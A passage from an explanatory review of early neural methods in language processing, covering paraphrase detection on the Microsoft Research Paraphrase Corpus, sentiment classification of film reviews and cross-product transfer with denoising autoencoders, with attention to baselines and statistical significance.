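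Baroni and colleagues had also tried many settings, but the counting methods in their comparison lacked some of word2vec's options, so the 2015 comparison by Levy, Goldberg and Dagan is a fairer test of whether prediction itself helps. It suggests that most of word2vec's advantage came from how a method treats the counts. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan also found that skip-gram never did much worse than the alternatives, was the fastest to train and needed the least memory.

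## Paraphrase detection

Paraphrase detection is the task of deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. A program that summarises several news reports can use it to avoid repeating a fact that two reporters worded differently. Word vectors describe only single words, so in 2011 a group at Stanford University trained a network to combine them into vectors for phrases and sentences. The group reported the highest accuracy on the standard test up to then.

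### The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus

*Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases* (Dolan and Brockett, 2005) describes that test, a collection of 5,801 sentence pairs from online news. Microsoft's researchers gathered articles about the same events over two years. They kept pairs of sentences that were similar in length, shared at least three words, and differed by at least eight added or deleted words. A support vector machine, trained on 10,000 other pairs, then identified likely paraphrases, and the researchers drew the final pairs from these at random. They had set the classifier to accept too many pairs so that the corpus would contain many near misses.

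Two people judged each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed. They accepted 3,900 pairs, or 67%, as paraphrases. Researchers normally train on 4,076 pairs and test on the other 1,725, of which 1,147 are paraphrases. A program that always answers "paraphrase" therefore has an accuracy and precision of 66.5% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 79.9%. An F1 of 80 on this corpus is barely better than that.

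The judges had loose instructions to decide whether two sentences, at a high level, "mean the same thing", and most of the pairs they accepted differ in some detail. For example, one sentence reports that Charles O. Prince will succeed Mr. Weill, and its accepted paraphrase adds that Prince was Weill's longtime confidant. Dolan and Brockett tried several ways of making the instructions more precise, but these usually reduced agreement between the judges.

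The usual figure for agreement between the judges is 83%, though Dolan and Brockett give 84%. Two people who each answered "paraphrase" at random 67% of the time would agree on 0.67² + 0.33² = 56% of the pairs, so the judges did much better than chance but still disagreed on about one pair in six.

A program can score above 83%, the rate at which the first two judges agree with each other, though many researchers have treated that figure as a ceiling. A program's score measures how often it matches the final label. When the first two judges disagree, the third sides with one of them, so on average each of the first two matches the final label on 83 + 17/2 = 91.5% of the pairs, although their own votes helped to decide it.

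People other than the original judges find the labels harder to match. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, gave five crowd workers brief instructions and 20 practice examples, then took their majority answer on 500 test pairs. That answer matched the label 80.8% of the time, whereas BERT, a pretrained language model, scored 85.4% on the full test. Nangia and Bowman blame imprecise guidelines. A program trained on thousands of labelled pairs can pick up the original judges' habits, which the workers had little chance to learn.

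### From word vectors to sentence vectors

In *Dynamic Pooling and Unfolding Recursive Autoencoders for Paraphrase Detection* (2011), Socher, Huang and colleagues started with a vector of 100 numbers for each word. Turian and colleagues had trained these vectors with Collobert and Weston's method. A parser then built a tree for each sentence, in which every node joins two parts. In "cats catch mice", "catch" and "mice" form a phrase, and "cats" joins that phrase to complete the sentence.

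At each node, one layer of a network turns the vectors of the two parts, *c*₁ and *c*₂, into a vector *p* for the whole:

*p* = *s*(*W*[*c*₁; *c*₂] + *b*).

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end into one vector of 200 numbers. Because *p* again has 100 numbers, the same layer can take it as an input at the next node up. The layer first computes a vector for "catch mice" and then one for "cats catch mice". For a long sentence, this produces a deep network with as many levels as the tree, but all the levels share the weights *W*.

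The layer is the encoder of an autoencoder, so training needs no labelled paraphrases. In the simpler version, which the group had also applied to opinions, a decoder reconstructs the two parts from *p*:

[*c*₁′; *c*₂′] = *s*(*W*′*p* + *d*).

Training reduces the squared difference between the parts and their reconstructions. High in the tree, however, the parts are outputs of the encoder, so training can lower the error just by making them smaller. To prevent this, Socher and colleagues had to scale every vector to the same length. The simpler version also gives a single word as much weight as the long phrase it is combined with.

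Their unfolding autoencoder avoids both problems by decoding all the way down to the words. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the vectors of "cats", "catch" and "mice", *y*₁ the vector of "catch mice" and *y*₂ that of the whole sentence. The decoder works in two steps:

[*x*₁′; *y*₁′] = *s*(*W*′*y*₂ + *d*), then [*x*₂′; *x*₃′] = *s*(*W*′*y*₁′ + *d*).

The error is the squared distance between the three original word vectors and the three reconstructed ones. A phrase now contributes one vector to the error for each word it contains.

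The group trained this autoencoder on 150,000 newspaper sentences. To test how much information a phrase vector retained, they decoded it and looked up the nearest word to each reconstructed vector. This recovered nearly all phrases of two or three words and many of up to five. Longer phrases came back with errors, such as "a pocket knife was found in his suitcase", which became "a bomb corpse was found in the mission". The vectors also represented different numbers similarly. The nearest neighbour of "Seventeen people were killed" was "Fourteen people were killed", which is similar in grammar and topic but gives a different death toll.

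### The similarity matrix and dynamic pooling

The system compares two sentences at every level of their trees because one vector of 100 numbers cannot hold all the information in a long sentence. A sentence of *n* words has *n* word vectors and *n* − 1 phrase vectors, for a total of 2*n* − 1. The system computes the distance between each of these vectors and each vector of the other sentence, which has *m* words, to fill a table of (2*n* − 1) × (2*m* − 1) distances. Sentences in the corpus average 21 words, and two sentences of that length give 41 × 41 = 1,681 distances. When similar words occur in the same order in both sentences, small distances line up near the table's diagonal.

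The size of the table varies with sentence length, but a classifier needs a fixed number of inputs. Dynamic pooling therefore divides the rows into 15 roughly equal groups, does the same with the columns, and keeps only the smallest distance in each of the 225 blocks. With 41 rows, for example, four groups have two rows and eleven have three. Taking the smallest distance preserves a close match anywhere in the block, which an average might hide. Image networks pool in a similar way, but with blocks of a fixed size.

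The classifier received the 225 distances and a few hand-designed features: whether the sentences contained the same numbers, how much their lengths differed, and what share of the words and phrases in each also occurred in the other. The group added the features about numbers because number words tend to have very similar vectors.

### A lead of about 12 test pairs

The strongest earlier systems in the group's comparison relied on the overlap between two sentences. In 2006, Stephen Wan and colleagues trained a support vector machine on shared words and grammatical relations. Das and Smith's *Paraphrase Identification as Probabilistic Quasi-Synchronous Recognition* (2009) combined a classifier that used 18 features of word overlap with a model of how one sentence's grammar could be rewritten as the other's.

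| System | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "paraphrase" | 66.5% | 79.9 |
| Wan and colleagues | 75.6% | 83.0 |
| Das and Smith | 76.1% | 82.7 |
| Socher and colleagues | 76.8% | 83.6 |

The network's lead of 0.7 points over Das and Smith is a relative error reduction of about 3%. It amounts to about 12 of the 1,725 test pairs, few enough that luck in the choice of pairs could explain it. The standard error of an accuracy of 76.8% is

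√(0.768 × 0.232 / 1,725) = 0.010,

or one percentage point, so the 95% range runs from about 74.8% to 78.8%.

This calculation is a little too pessimistic for comparing two systems on the same pairs, because pairs that both get right, or both get wrong, reveal nothing about which is better. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, recommend McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements. If one system alone is right on *m* pairs and the other alone on *n* pairs, the test computes

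(*m* − *n*)² / (*m* + *n*),

and the difference is significant at the usual 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

Here *m* − *n* is about 12, but neither group published the number of disagreements. For several pairings of their own systems, Das and Smith report how often at least one of the two was right. By these figures, two very similar systems disagreed on about 165 test pairs and two dissimilar ones on about 300. The statistic is then 144/165 = 0.87 or 144/300 = 0.48, far below 3.84. If the two groups' systems were equally good, a gap this wide would still appear between a third and half of the time. To be significant, the lead would have to be 25 to 34 pairs, or about 1.5 to 2 points.

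Das and Smith's system beat their reimplementation of Wan's by 11 pairs, a lead they reported was not significant. The corpus remained too small to detect typical gains reliably as systems improved. By 2020 the best accuracy was 92%, and Card and colleagues estimated that a new system would have to gain about 1.6 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The average claimed gain was 0.63 points.

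### Which parts of the system mattered

Socher and colleagues also tested versions of their system with one part removed or replaced:

| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Full system | 76.8% |
| Extra hidden layers at each node | 76.6% |
| Plain averaging instead of an autoencoder | 75.9% |
| Simpler autoencoder instead of the unfolding one | 75.5% |
| Distance between the two sentence vectors instead of the pooled table | 74.2% |
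| Hand-designed features only | 73.2% |
| Histogram of the distances instead of the pooled table | 73.0% |
| Pooled table without hand-designed features | 72.6% |

In the averaging version, the vector at each node is the mean of the two below it, so the model doesn't learn how to combine words. It scored only 0.9 points lower, a difference of about 16 pairs, which could again be due to chance. The simpler autoencoder did slightly worse than averaging. Extra hidden layers slowed training without raising accuracy. The group suggests that training may have got stuck in poor solutions.

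The pooled table made a larger difference. Replacing it with a histogram, which records how many distances are small or large but not where they occur, lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, or about 66 pairs. Removing the hand-designed features lowered it by 4.2 points, and those features alone did slightly better than the pooled table alone. The system thus depended on a parser, a clever way of comparing sentences and a few hand-designed features. The part that learned to combine words added little that the test could detect.

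The word vectors were also learned, and every version that used distances relied on them. The group did not test the system without them, so their contribution is unknown.

### The review's account of the result

Bengio and colleagues list this system among the successes of learned representations and wrongly credit it with "almost doubling the F1 score for paraphrase detection". The F1 rose from 83.0, the best earlier score in Socher's comparison, to 83.6. Almost doubling it would have required an earlier score in the 40s, but even a program that always answers "paraphrase" scores 79.9. The margin over that program did not almost double either, since it grew only from 3.1 points to 3.7. A true doubling of the F1 would have been the most dramatic gain for language on the review's list.

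### Translation metrics do as well

The network held the record for less than a year. BLEU and similar metrics score a machine's translation by comparing it with a human one, which is nearly the same task as detecting a paraphrase. In *Re-examining Machine Translation Metrics for Paraphrase Identification*, Madnani, Tetreault and Chodorow (2012) computed eight such metrics for each pair of sentences and passed them to a combination of three standard classifiers. Using only these scores as features, they reached 77.4% accuracy and an F1 of 84.1.

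One metric, TERp, reached 74.3% on its own. It counts the edits needed to turn one sentence into the other, and allows for synonyms, different forms of a word and known paraphrases of short phrases. Three older metrics together reached 74.1%, and adding newer ones gradually raised the score.

The metrics' lead over the network is about 10 pairs, so it is no more significant than the network's lead over Das and Smith. The result is best read as a tie between a trained network and a set of tools that other researchers had built for translation. Madnani and colleagues also list a 2006 system by Zornitsa Kozareva and Andrés Montoyo that had 76.6% accuracy but an F1 of only 79.6. Socher and colleagues cite that system but leave it out of their table. Their network's lead over it in accuracy was three or four pairs.

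Madnani and colleagues then examined 100 test pairs that none of their systems classified correctly, and found that the judges had been inconsistent. When only one sentence named the speaker of a quotation, the judges sometimes labeled the pair as paraphrases and sometimes did not. They also labeled some pairs as different when the only difference was a pronoun in place of a name, although the guidelines told them to treat the two as equivalent.

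Dates and sums of money caused another problem. The judges saw placeholders instead of the actual values, but the published corpus contains the original text. As a result, one pair labeled as a paraphrase matches expected expenses of $2.3 billion with research spending of $4.4 billion, and a program that rejects the pair because the sums differ is marked wrong.

### Learning from counts

The next large improvement also came without a neural network. Ji and Eisenstein (2013), in *Discriminative Improvements to Distributional Sentence Similarity*, made a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each word, pair of neighbouring words and pair of grammatically related words. They weighted each column by how well it separated paraphrases from other pairs. If one sentence of a pair contains "not", the other contains it 66% of the time when the two are paraphrases and 31% otherwise, so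 "not" gets a high weight. The figures for "then" are 33% and 32%, so its weight is close to zero.

Ji and Eisenstein compressed the table into 400 numbers per sentence with matrix factorisation, a method related to the one Levy and Goldberg compared with skip-gram. A linear classifier took as input the sum and absolute difference of the two sentences' vectors, along with ten features measuring word and grammar overlap. It reached 80.4% accuracy and an F1 of 86.0.

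The compression had used the test sentences, though not their labels. Without those sentences, accuracy was 79.9%, which still meant about 44 more pairs classified correctly than with the translation metrics, a difference probably too large to be due to chance. But when Yin and Schütze (2016) rebuilt this version for *Discriminative Phrase Embedding for Paraphrase Identification*, it scored only 77.8%.

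In Yin and Schütze's experiments, adding up the word2vec vectors of each sentence gave 70.8%, well below the 77.4% of the translation metrics. Combining the metrics with these unweighted vectors gave 74.6%, worse than the metrics alone. The vectors improved on the metrics only when Yin and Schütze used labelled pairs to weight words and phrases, as Ji and Eisenstein had, and estimated weights for unfamiliar ones from their nearest neighbours. The combination then reached 78.7%.

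Results on this corpus may also understate what learned representations can do. They are supposed to recognise the same meaning in different words, but Microsoft excluded every pair with fewer than three words in common. Das and Smith add that a support vector machine using word overlap was bound to do well, because a similar one had chosen the pairs. The 2011 result is therefore good evidence that a network built on learned word vectors could match several years of work on overlap features, but not that it brought a large gain or that the learned way of combining words was better than taking an average.

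## Sentiment analysis

Sentiment analysis is the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable opinion. Bengio and colleagues cite two experiments from 2011 as successes in this task. In one, on how a network combines words, the Stanford group that built the paraphrase system classified single sentences from film reviews. In the other, on transfer, Bengio and two co-authors trained a system on reviews of one type of product, such as books, and tested it on reviews of another, such as kitchen appliances.

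### Short film reviews

The film-review collection that Bo Pang and Lillian Lee published in 2005 contains 10,662 one-sentence excerpts, half positive and half negative. Each label reflects the reviewer's overall verdict on the film, so even a sentence that sounds neutral is labeled positive or negative.

Many systems represented a sentence only by its words and ignored their order. *Semi-Supervised Recursive Autoencoders for Predicting Sentiment Distributions* (Socher, Pennington and colleagues, 2011) contrasts "white blood cells destroying an infection", which is good news, with "an infection destroying white blood cells", which uses the same words but is bad news. The best earlier system, built by Tetsuji Nakagawa and colleagues in 2010, handled word order with a parser and hand-made lists of positive words, negative words and expressions that reverse an opinion.

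The Stanford system used recursive autoencoders, as the paraphrase system did, but needed no parser. It tried every pair of neighbouring words, merged the pair that it could reconstruct with the smallest error, and continued until one vector remained for the whole sentence. At every merge it also predicted the label from the new vector. Training reduced

*α* × (reconstruction error) + (1 − *α*) × (error in predicting the label).

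"Good" and "bad" occur in much the same contexts, so training on unlabelled text gives them similar vectors, which training on labels moves apart. The best value of *α* on held-out reviews was 0.2, which puts most of the weight on the labels.

The network classified 77.7% of the film sentences correctly, against 77.3% for Nakagawa's system, a relative error reduction of about 2%. With random starting vectors instead of pretrained ones, it reached 76.8%. On MPQA, a collection of very short opinion phrases, it scored 86.4%, against 86.1% for Nakagawa's system. But Socher and colleagues had added Nakagawa's list of opinion words to the training data, and without it the network scored 86.0%.

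The network did better on a new collection of anonymous confessions from a website called the Experience Project, where readers respond to a story with one of five reactions, such as "Sorry, hugs" or "I understand". It correctly predicted the most common reaction for 50.1% of the test stories, compared with 47.0% for a classifier with hand-designed features and 46.4% for one that used only the list of words in each story. The network made roughly 57 fewer errors on 1,840 stories than the better of these classifiers, a reduction of about 6%, which is probably too large to be luck. However, Socher and colleagues had to put together these baselines themselves, so they did not compare the network with a system that another group had tuned for the task.

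### A linear classifier with word pairs

A year later, a much simpler method beat the network on the film sentences. *Baselines and Bigrams* (Wang and Manning, 2012) used a linear classifier whose features were single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Manning had also co-written the network paper.

For each feature, the method computes a log-count ratio. Let *p* be one plus the number of positive training reviews that contain the feature, and let *P* be the sum of *p* over all features. Let *q* and *Q* be the same quantities for negative reviews. The ratio is

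*r* = log[(*p* / *P*) / (*q* / *Q*)].

The log-count ratio is positive for features more typical of positive reviews and negative for those more typical of negative reviews. Adding one to each count avoids taking the logarithm of zero when a feature never occurs in one class.

Suppose the training data consist of two positive reviews, "not bad" and "great fun", and two negative ones, "not great" and "bad plot". They contain nine features, and *P* and *Q* are both 15:

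| Features | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | *r* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not", "bad", "great" | 1 | 1 | log(2/2) = 0 |
| "fun", "not bad", "great fun" | 1 | 0 | log(2/1) = 0.69 |
| "plot", "not great", "bad plot" | 0 | 1 | log(1/2) = −0.69 |

Naive Bayes, one of the oldest methods for classifying text, adds up the log ratios of the features in a review, plus an offset that is zero when the classes are equally large. The new review "not bad overall" gets 0 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 0.69 for the pair "not bad", so the method classifies it as positive. With single words alone the score would be zero, because "not" and "bad" each occur once in each class. Word pairs capture a small amount of word order without a parser or a neural network.

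Naive Bayes treats every feature as independent evidence, which leads it to count related features twice. A support vector machine avoids this by learning a weight *w* for each feature from all the training reviews together. Wang and Manning combined the two methods:

score = *b* + the sum, over the features *j* in the review, of *r*ⱼ × [(1 − *β*)*m* + *βw*ⱼ].

Here *b* is an offset and *m* is the average size of the support vector machine's weights. If *β* is zero, every feature has the same weight and the method ranks reviews as Naive Bayes does. If *β* is one, only the learned weights count. Wang and Manning set *β* to 0.25, so the learned weights change the result mainly when they are large.

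The accuracies on the film sentences were:

| Method | Single words | Words and word pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes | 77.9% | 79.0% |
| Support vector machine | 76.2% | 77.7% |
| Combination | 78.1% | 79.4% |

Wang and Manning estimated that a lead on this collection must be about 0.8 points to be statistically significant. By that estimate, the network's 0.4-point lead over Nakagawa's system is not significant, but the combined classifier's 1.7-point lead over the network is, and it amounts to about 8% fewer errors. Even Naive Bayes with single words did as well as the network. On MPQA, the combined classifier and the network scored about the same, at 86.3% and 86.4%.

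The linear method also did well on longer texts. On a test with 25,000 full-length film reviews from IMDB, it reached 91.2% accuracy, against 88.9% for a system that had learned word vectors partly from unlabelled reviews. Word pairs raised accuracy in all of Wang and Manning's sentiment tests, but made little difference for sorting newsgroup posts by topic. A single word such as "baseball" often identifies a topic, whereas an opinion may depend on the word that modifies a noun or verb. Adding sequences of three words slightly lowered accuracy.

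Researchers had therefore been comparing new systems with weak baselines. The work's project page, Stanford NLP's *Baselines and Bigrams*, adds that at least two more 2012 conference papers reported results on these collections no better than those of a linear classifier using word pairs.

### The Sentiment Treebank

A single label for a whole sentence gives a network little information about how each word affects the meaning. For *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (2013), Socher, Perelygin and colleagues therefore collected labels for the parts of sentences. They ran a parser over Pang and Lee's film review excerpts, which gave 11,855 sentences and 215,154 distinct phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The raters saw the phrases in random order so that the surrounding text would not influence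 them.

In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, most short phrases are neutral, and strong opinions tend to appear in longer ones. Researchers use the treebank either to sort sentences into five classes, from very negative to very positive, or to distinguish only positive from negative, leaving out neutral sentences.

The Stanford group also changed how the network combines two parts of a sentence, which it had previously done with a weighted sum. Suppose one number in a word's vector is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad", and another is 1 for "not" and 0 for other words. In a weighted sum, "not" shifts "good" and "bad" in the same direction, although it should reverse both. The network can reverse them by multiplying the two numbers and adding −2 times the product to the first number, so that "not good" gets 1 − 2 = −1 and "not bad" gets −1 + 2 = 1.

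The new network, called a recursive neural tensor network, includes such products. For two parts with vectors *b* and *c*, it joins them into one list *x* and computes each number of the phrase vector as

*p*ₖ = *s*(the sum over all *i* and *j* of *V*ₖ(*i*, *j*) × *x*ᵢ × *x*ⱼ + *W*ₖ·*x*).

The table *V*ₖ holds a learned weight for every pair of numbers in *x*. The same tables serve for every phrase, whatever its words.

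The tensor network classified sentences as positive or negative with 85.4% accuracy. Socher and colleagues present this as a rise from 80%, which earlier systems had not exceeded for several years. Much of the rise came from the data. Naive Bayes with word pairs also improved, from 79.0% on the film excerpts to 83.1% on the Treebank, which has many more labels and a test set without neutral sentences. It is fairer to compare the two systems on the Treebank, where the tensor network made about 14% fewer errors than Naive Bayes, or 42 fewer on the 1,821 test sentences.

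In the experiments on negation, the tensor network was the only model that tracked how a negating word changed both positive and negative phrases. On the five-class task, it correctly classified 80.7% of phrases of all lengths, but many of these were short phrases, most of them neutral. Its accuracy on whole sentences was 45.7%.

The group no longer trained the network to reconstruct its input, since early experiments showed that this was unnecessary with so many labels. Unsupervised pretraining had also lost most of its value in speech recognition once labels were plentiful. The Association for Computational Linguistics later gave Socher and colleagues its ten-year Test of Time award, and the Treebank became a standard test for pretrained language models.

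### How much word order and depth added

The tensor network needs a parse tree and heavy computation at every node. The network in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) needs neither. It closely follows the design Collobert and colleagues used for semantic roles, with 100 feature detectors of each of three lengths (three, four and five words). It keeps only each detector's highest value, so a sentence becomes 300 numbers, which go directly to the predictor.

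Kim's network scored 76.1% on the film excerpts when its word vectors started at random and 81.0% when it used fixed word2vec vectors, which Google had trained on 100 billion words of news. Letting training adjust those vectors raised the score to 81.5%. Pretrained vectors thus removed up to 23% of the errors, more than Kim had expected. The network did worse than Wang and Manning's linear classifier when its vectors started at random, but made about 10% fewer errors than that classifier when it used pretrained vectors.

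The fixed vectors were not trained on film reviews, so this is a case of feature reuse, which Kim compares to the reuse of ImageNet features reported by Razavian and colleagues. Adjusting the vectors added information about opinions. Before training on the Treebank, the nearest neighbours of "good" included "bad"; after it, they were "nice", "decent", "solid" and "terrific". Kim also tried the vectors that Collobert and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia, which worked far less well, but could not tell whether the training method or the smaller amount of text caused this.

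The network beat the best earlier results on four of seven tasks. One of the exceptions was sorting questions by the kind of answer they require, where a support vector machine with 60 hand-written rules and other designed features scored 95.0% and the best version of the network scored 93.6%. *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes Kim's design as a strong contender to replace linear classifiers as the standard baseline for text, because it is simple and performs well.

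Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, went further and ignored word order altogether. Their network averages the vectors of all the words in a sentence, passes the average through three hidden layers and predicts the label. During training it applies dropout to whole words, leaving out a random 30% of them each time. The table compares it with the other systems:

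| System | Film excerpts | Treebank, positive or negative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive Bayes with word pairs | 79.0% | 83.1% |
| Recursive autoencoder | 77.7% | 82.4% |
| Tensor network | not tested | 85.4% |
| Averaging, no hidden layer | 79.0% | 83.6% |
| Averaging, three hidden layers, random starting vectors | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Averaging, three hidden layers, pretrained vectors | 80.3% | 86.3% |
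| Kim's network, random starting vectors | 76.1% | 82.7% |
| Kim's network, pretrained and adjusted vectors | 81.5% | 87.2% |
| Kim's network, one fixed and one adjusted set of vectors | 81.1% | 88.1% |

Adding hidden layers reduced the averaging network's errors by about 16% on the Treebank and 6% on the film excerpts. Iyyer and colleagues explored why by replacing "awesome" with "the worst" in the sentence "the film's performances were awesome". This hardly changed the average of the word vectors, but each further layer made the difference larger, up to a point. Accuracy was highest with two or three layers.

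Pretrained vectors helped slightly more than depth, removing 18% of the errors on the Treebank. The vectors contained information about opinions before any training on reviews. Iyyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the vectors of 3,000 words from a list of positive and negative words, and it correctly classified over 95% of another 1,000 words from the list.

Word order added less than the designers of tree-based networks had hoped. The averaging network outscored the tensor network, though it had the advantage of pretrained vectors. A more advanced tree-based network reached 86.9%, only 0.6 points more than averaging. Kim's best network, which uses word order within short phrases, made 13% fewer errors than averaging on the Treebank, but it used different pretrained vectors, so word order may not account for all of this gain. Averaging also trained faster, taking 136 seconds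 for one pass through the training data, compared with 2,452 for Kim's network.

Word order should matter most in sentences with negation. Iyyer and colleagues collected 92 Treebank sentences containing both "not" and "but", and compared their averaging network with a deep recursive network that follows the parse tree. On the five-class task, the averaging network got 53.3% right and the recursive network 51.1%, a difference of two sentences. Among the 48 sentences with a positive label, the recursive network got two more right. Both networks treated "not" largely as a sign of a negative opinion, which is usually correct in film reviews. Both also labeled "the movie was not bad" negative. Understanding grammar therefore seldom improves a system's score on these collections.

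On long reviews, even the best averaging network was less accurate (89.4% on the IMDB test) than Wang and Manning's linear classifier (91.2%). A long review contains many opinion words and word pairs, so a classifier has less need to share information between similar words.

### Transfer between types of product

Reviewers describe different products in different words. An appliance may be "sturdy" or "malfunctioning", and a film "thrilling" or "hilarious". A classifier trained only on film reviews has no basis for giving "malfunctioning" a weight. Labelling reviews of every type of product would be expensive, but shops have many unlabelled reviews.

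Glorot, Bordes and Bengio (2011), in *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification*, used a denoising autoencoder to learn from unlabelled reviews. They worked with more than 340,000 Amazon reviews of 22 types of product, but made most of their comparisons with earlier methods on a smaller benchmark of four types: books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. Each of the four has 2,000 labelled reviews, half positive and half negative, with 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. Each also has a few thousand unlabelled reviews.

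The system represents each review as a list of zeros and ones that records which of the 5,000 most common words and word pairs it contains. Training then changes ones to zeros, usually with a probability of 0.8, and adjusts the autoencoder to restore the original list. This step uses reviews of all the product types and no labels. Finally, a linear support vector machine learns from the autoencoder's codes for labelled reviews of one product type, and the researchers test it on another type.

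Chen, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation*, explain why autoencoders help a sentiment classifier work on a new kind of product. Suppose the labelled reviews are about books and the test reviews are about kitchen appliances. The pair "energy efficient" never occurs in the book reviews, so a classifier trained on raw words ignores it. But in the unlabelled kitchen reviews it often occurs with "good" or "love". An autoencoder trained to restore missing words learns this connection, so it represents "energy efficient" similarly to words that book reviewers use.

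### Transfer loss and transfer ratio

Glorot and colleagues measured transfer against a fixed reference, a linear classifier on raw words that both learns from and is tested on the target product. If *e*(*S*, *T*) is a system's error when it learns from labelled reviews of type *S* and the test is on type *T*, and *e*ᵦ(*T*, *T*) is the reference error, then

transfer loss = *e*(*S*, *T*) − *e*ᵦ(*T*, *T*),

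transfer ratio = *e*(*S*, *T*) / *e*ᵦ(*T*, *T*).

Suppose the reference classifier misjudges 12% of kitchen reviews after training on kitchen reviews, and another system misjudges 15% of them after training on book reviews. The transfer loss is 3 points and the transfer ratio is 15 / 12 = 1.25. The ratio is better for averaging over products of unequal difficulty. If error rises from 4% to 5% on one product and from 20% to 21% on another, the loss is 1 point for both, but the ratios are 1.25 and 1.05.

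The four product types in the benchmark allow 12 transfers. The autoencoder system had the lowest loss in 11 of them, and in 8 its lead was statistically significant. For every target product, the system did better than the reference classifier when transferring from one of the sources, so its loss was negative even though it had seen no labels for the target. Training the autoencoder on all four types also worked better than training it on only the two types involved in a transfer.

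The average error over the 12 transfers was 24.3% for a classifier trained on raw words without adaptation, 21.3% for spectral feature alignment (an earlier method that groups the words of different products), and 16.7% for the autoencoder system. The autoencoder system therefore made 31% fewer errors than the raw-word classifier and 22% fewer than spectral feature alignment. These gains are among the largest for language on the review's list. Glorot and colleagues took the earlier methods' results from the original papers, which had split the data differently but into sets of the same sizes.

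They also tested transfer among all 22 types:

| System | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Linear classifier on raw words | 14.5% |
| Network with one hidden layer, no unlabelled data | 13.9% |
| Autoencoder with one layer | 11.5% |
| Autoencoder with three layers | 10.9% |

The unlabelled data gave most of the improvement, and the two extra layers removed only about 5% of the errors that remained. Error rates are lower than on the benchmark partly because most Amazon reviews are positive. A program that labelled every review positive would be wrong about 19% of the time on average. The classifier on raw words improved on that by only 4 or 5 percentage points, and the three-layer autoencoder by about 8.

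### Why product types became easier to tell apart

A theory of transfer by Shai Ben-David and colleagues suggested that a good representation should make reviews of different products look alike. The theory sets an upper limit on a model's error on a new type of data, and the limit rises with the distance between the new data and the training data. Researchers estimate this distance by training a linear classifier to tell the two types apart. If the classifier is wrong on a share *ε* of test cases, the distance is 2(1 − 2*ε*), which is 0 for guessing (*ε* = 0.5) and 2 for perfect separation.

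The autoencoder's codes increased this distance. A classifier could tell a book review from a kitchen review more easily with the codes than with raw words, even though opinion classifiers trained on the codes transferred better between products. Glorot and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder had separated information about the product from information about the opinion. If one feature indicates that a review is about a kitchen appliance and another indicates that the writer is pleased, the product types are easy to tell apart, and the opinion classifier can rely on the second feature, which works the same way for both products. The theory allows for this because it sets only an upper limit on the error, which can rise while the actual error falls.

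To test the explanation, Glorot and colleagues trained classifiers restricted to few features. Six distinguished one product type from another, and five classified opinions. The two groups often used the same features when trained on raw words, but shared far fewer when trained on the autoencoder's codes. This fits the prior that data arise from several causes that vary separately, and it is one of the few experiments from the period that tested the idea on text.

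Chen and colleagues found the same increase in distance with a different method and offer a simpler explanation. Because the method learns without labels, it produces a better description of the whole review, which helps with any question about it. It may, for example, infer "DVD player" from "Blu-ray", which reveals little about the writer's opinion but helps distinguish electronics from books. The two explanations are compatible, but Chen and colleagues' explanation does not require single features to correspond to single causes.

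### Linear denoisers

Glorot's autoencoder was slow to train and had many settings to tune. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a single table of weights *W* that reconstructs the original review *x* from the damaged one *x̃*, with no hidden layer. Training minimises the average of

‖*x* − *Wx̃*‖²

over all possible ways of damaging the reviews. Since *W* is linear, there is an exact formula for the best value, and no damaged review is ever needed. Let *S*(*a*, *b*) be the number of reviews that contain both word *a* and word *b*, and *q* the probability that a word survives the damage. Then

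*W* = *PQ*⁻¹,

where *P*(*a*, *b*) = *q* × *S*(*a*, *b*), while *Q*(*a*, *b*) = *q*² × *S*(*a*, *b*) for two different words and *q* × *S*(*a*, *a*) for a word with itself. The square appears because two different words must both survive.

In an invented example, "energy efficient" occurs in 10 reviews, "love" in 10, and both together in 8. Half of the words survive, so *q* = 0.5. The entries of *P* are 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere, and those of *Q* are 5 and 2. Without the offset, the formula gives a *W* with 17/21 = 0.81 on the diagonal and 10/21 = 0.48 elsewhere. A review that contains "energy efficient" but not "love" gets 0.81 for "energy efficient" and 0.48 for "love". A classifier trained on book reviews, with a positive weight for "love", would now score the kitchen review as partly favourable.

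The outputs pass through a fixed non-linear function and become the input to the next layer, for which the formula gives another table. The classifier receives the outputs of all the layers together with the original words. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 20 larger product types, which allow 380 transfers:

| System | Average error | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier on raw words | 13.93% | |
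| Autoencoder, one layer | 10.50% | over two days |
| Linear denoisers, one layer | 11.50% | about five minutes |
| Linear denoisers, three layers | 10.47% | 14 minutes |
| Linear denoisers, five layers | 10.33% | |

Five linear layers removed 26% of the baseline's errors, and the autoencoder removed 25%. On the benchmark of four product types, the linear denoisers had lower transfer loss in 10 of 12 cases. The comparison used a one-layer autoencoder because Chen and colleagues could not obtain the code for a deeper one.

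Five layers made 10% fewer errors than one. Stacking improved the results even without the non-linear function, though less than with it. But a learned non-linear hidden layer was unnecessary. The first table *W* depends only on how often words occur together, much as skip-gram approximates a table of word counts. The unlabelled text and the task of restoring missing words therefore mattered more than the neural network that Glorot and colleagues had used for that task.

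### Later tests of why autoencoders helped

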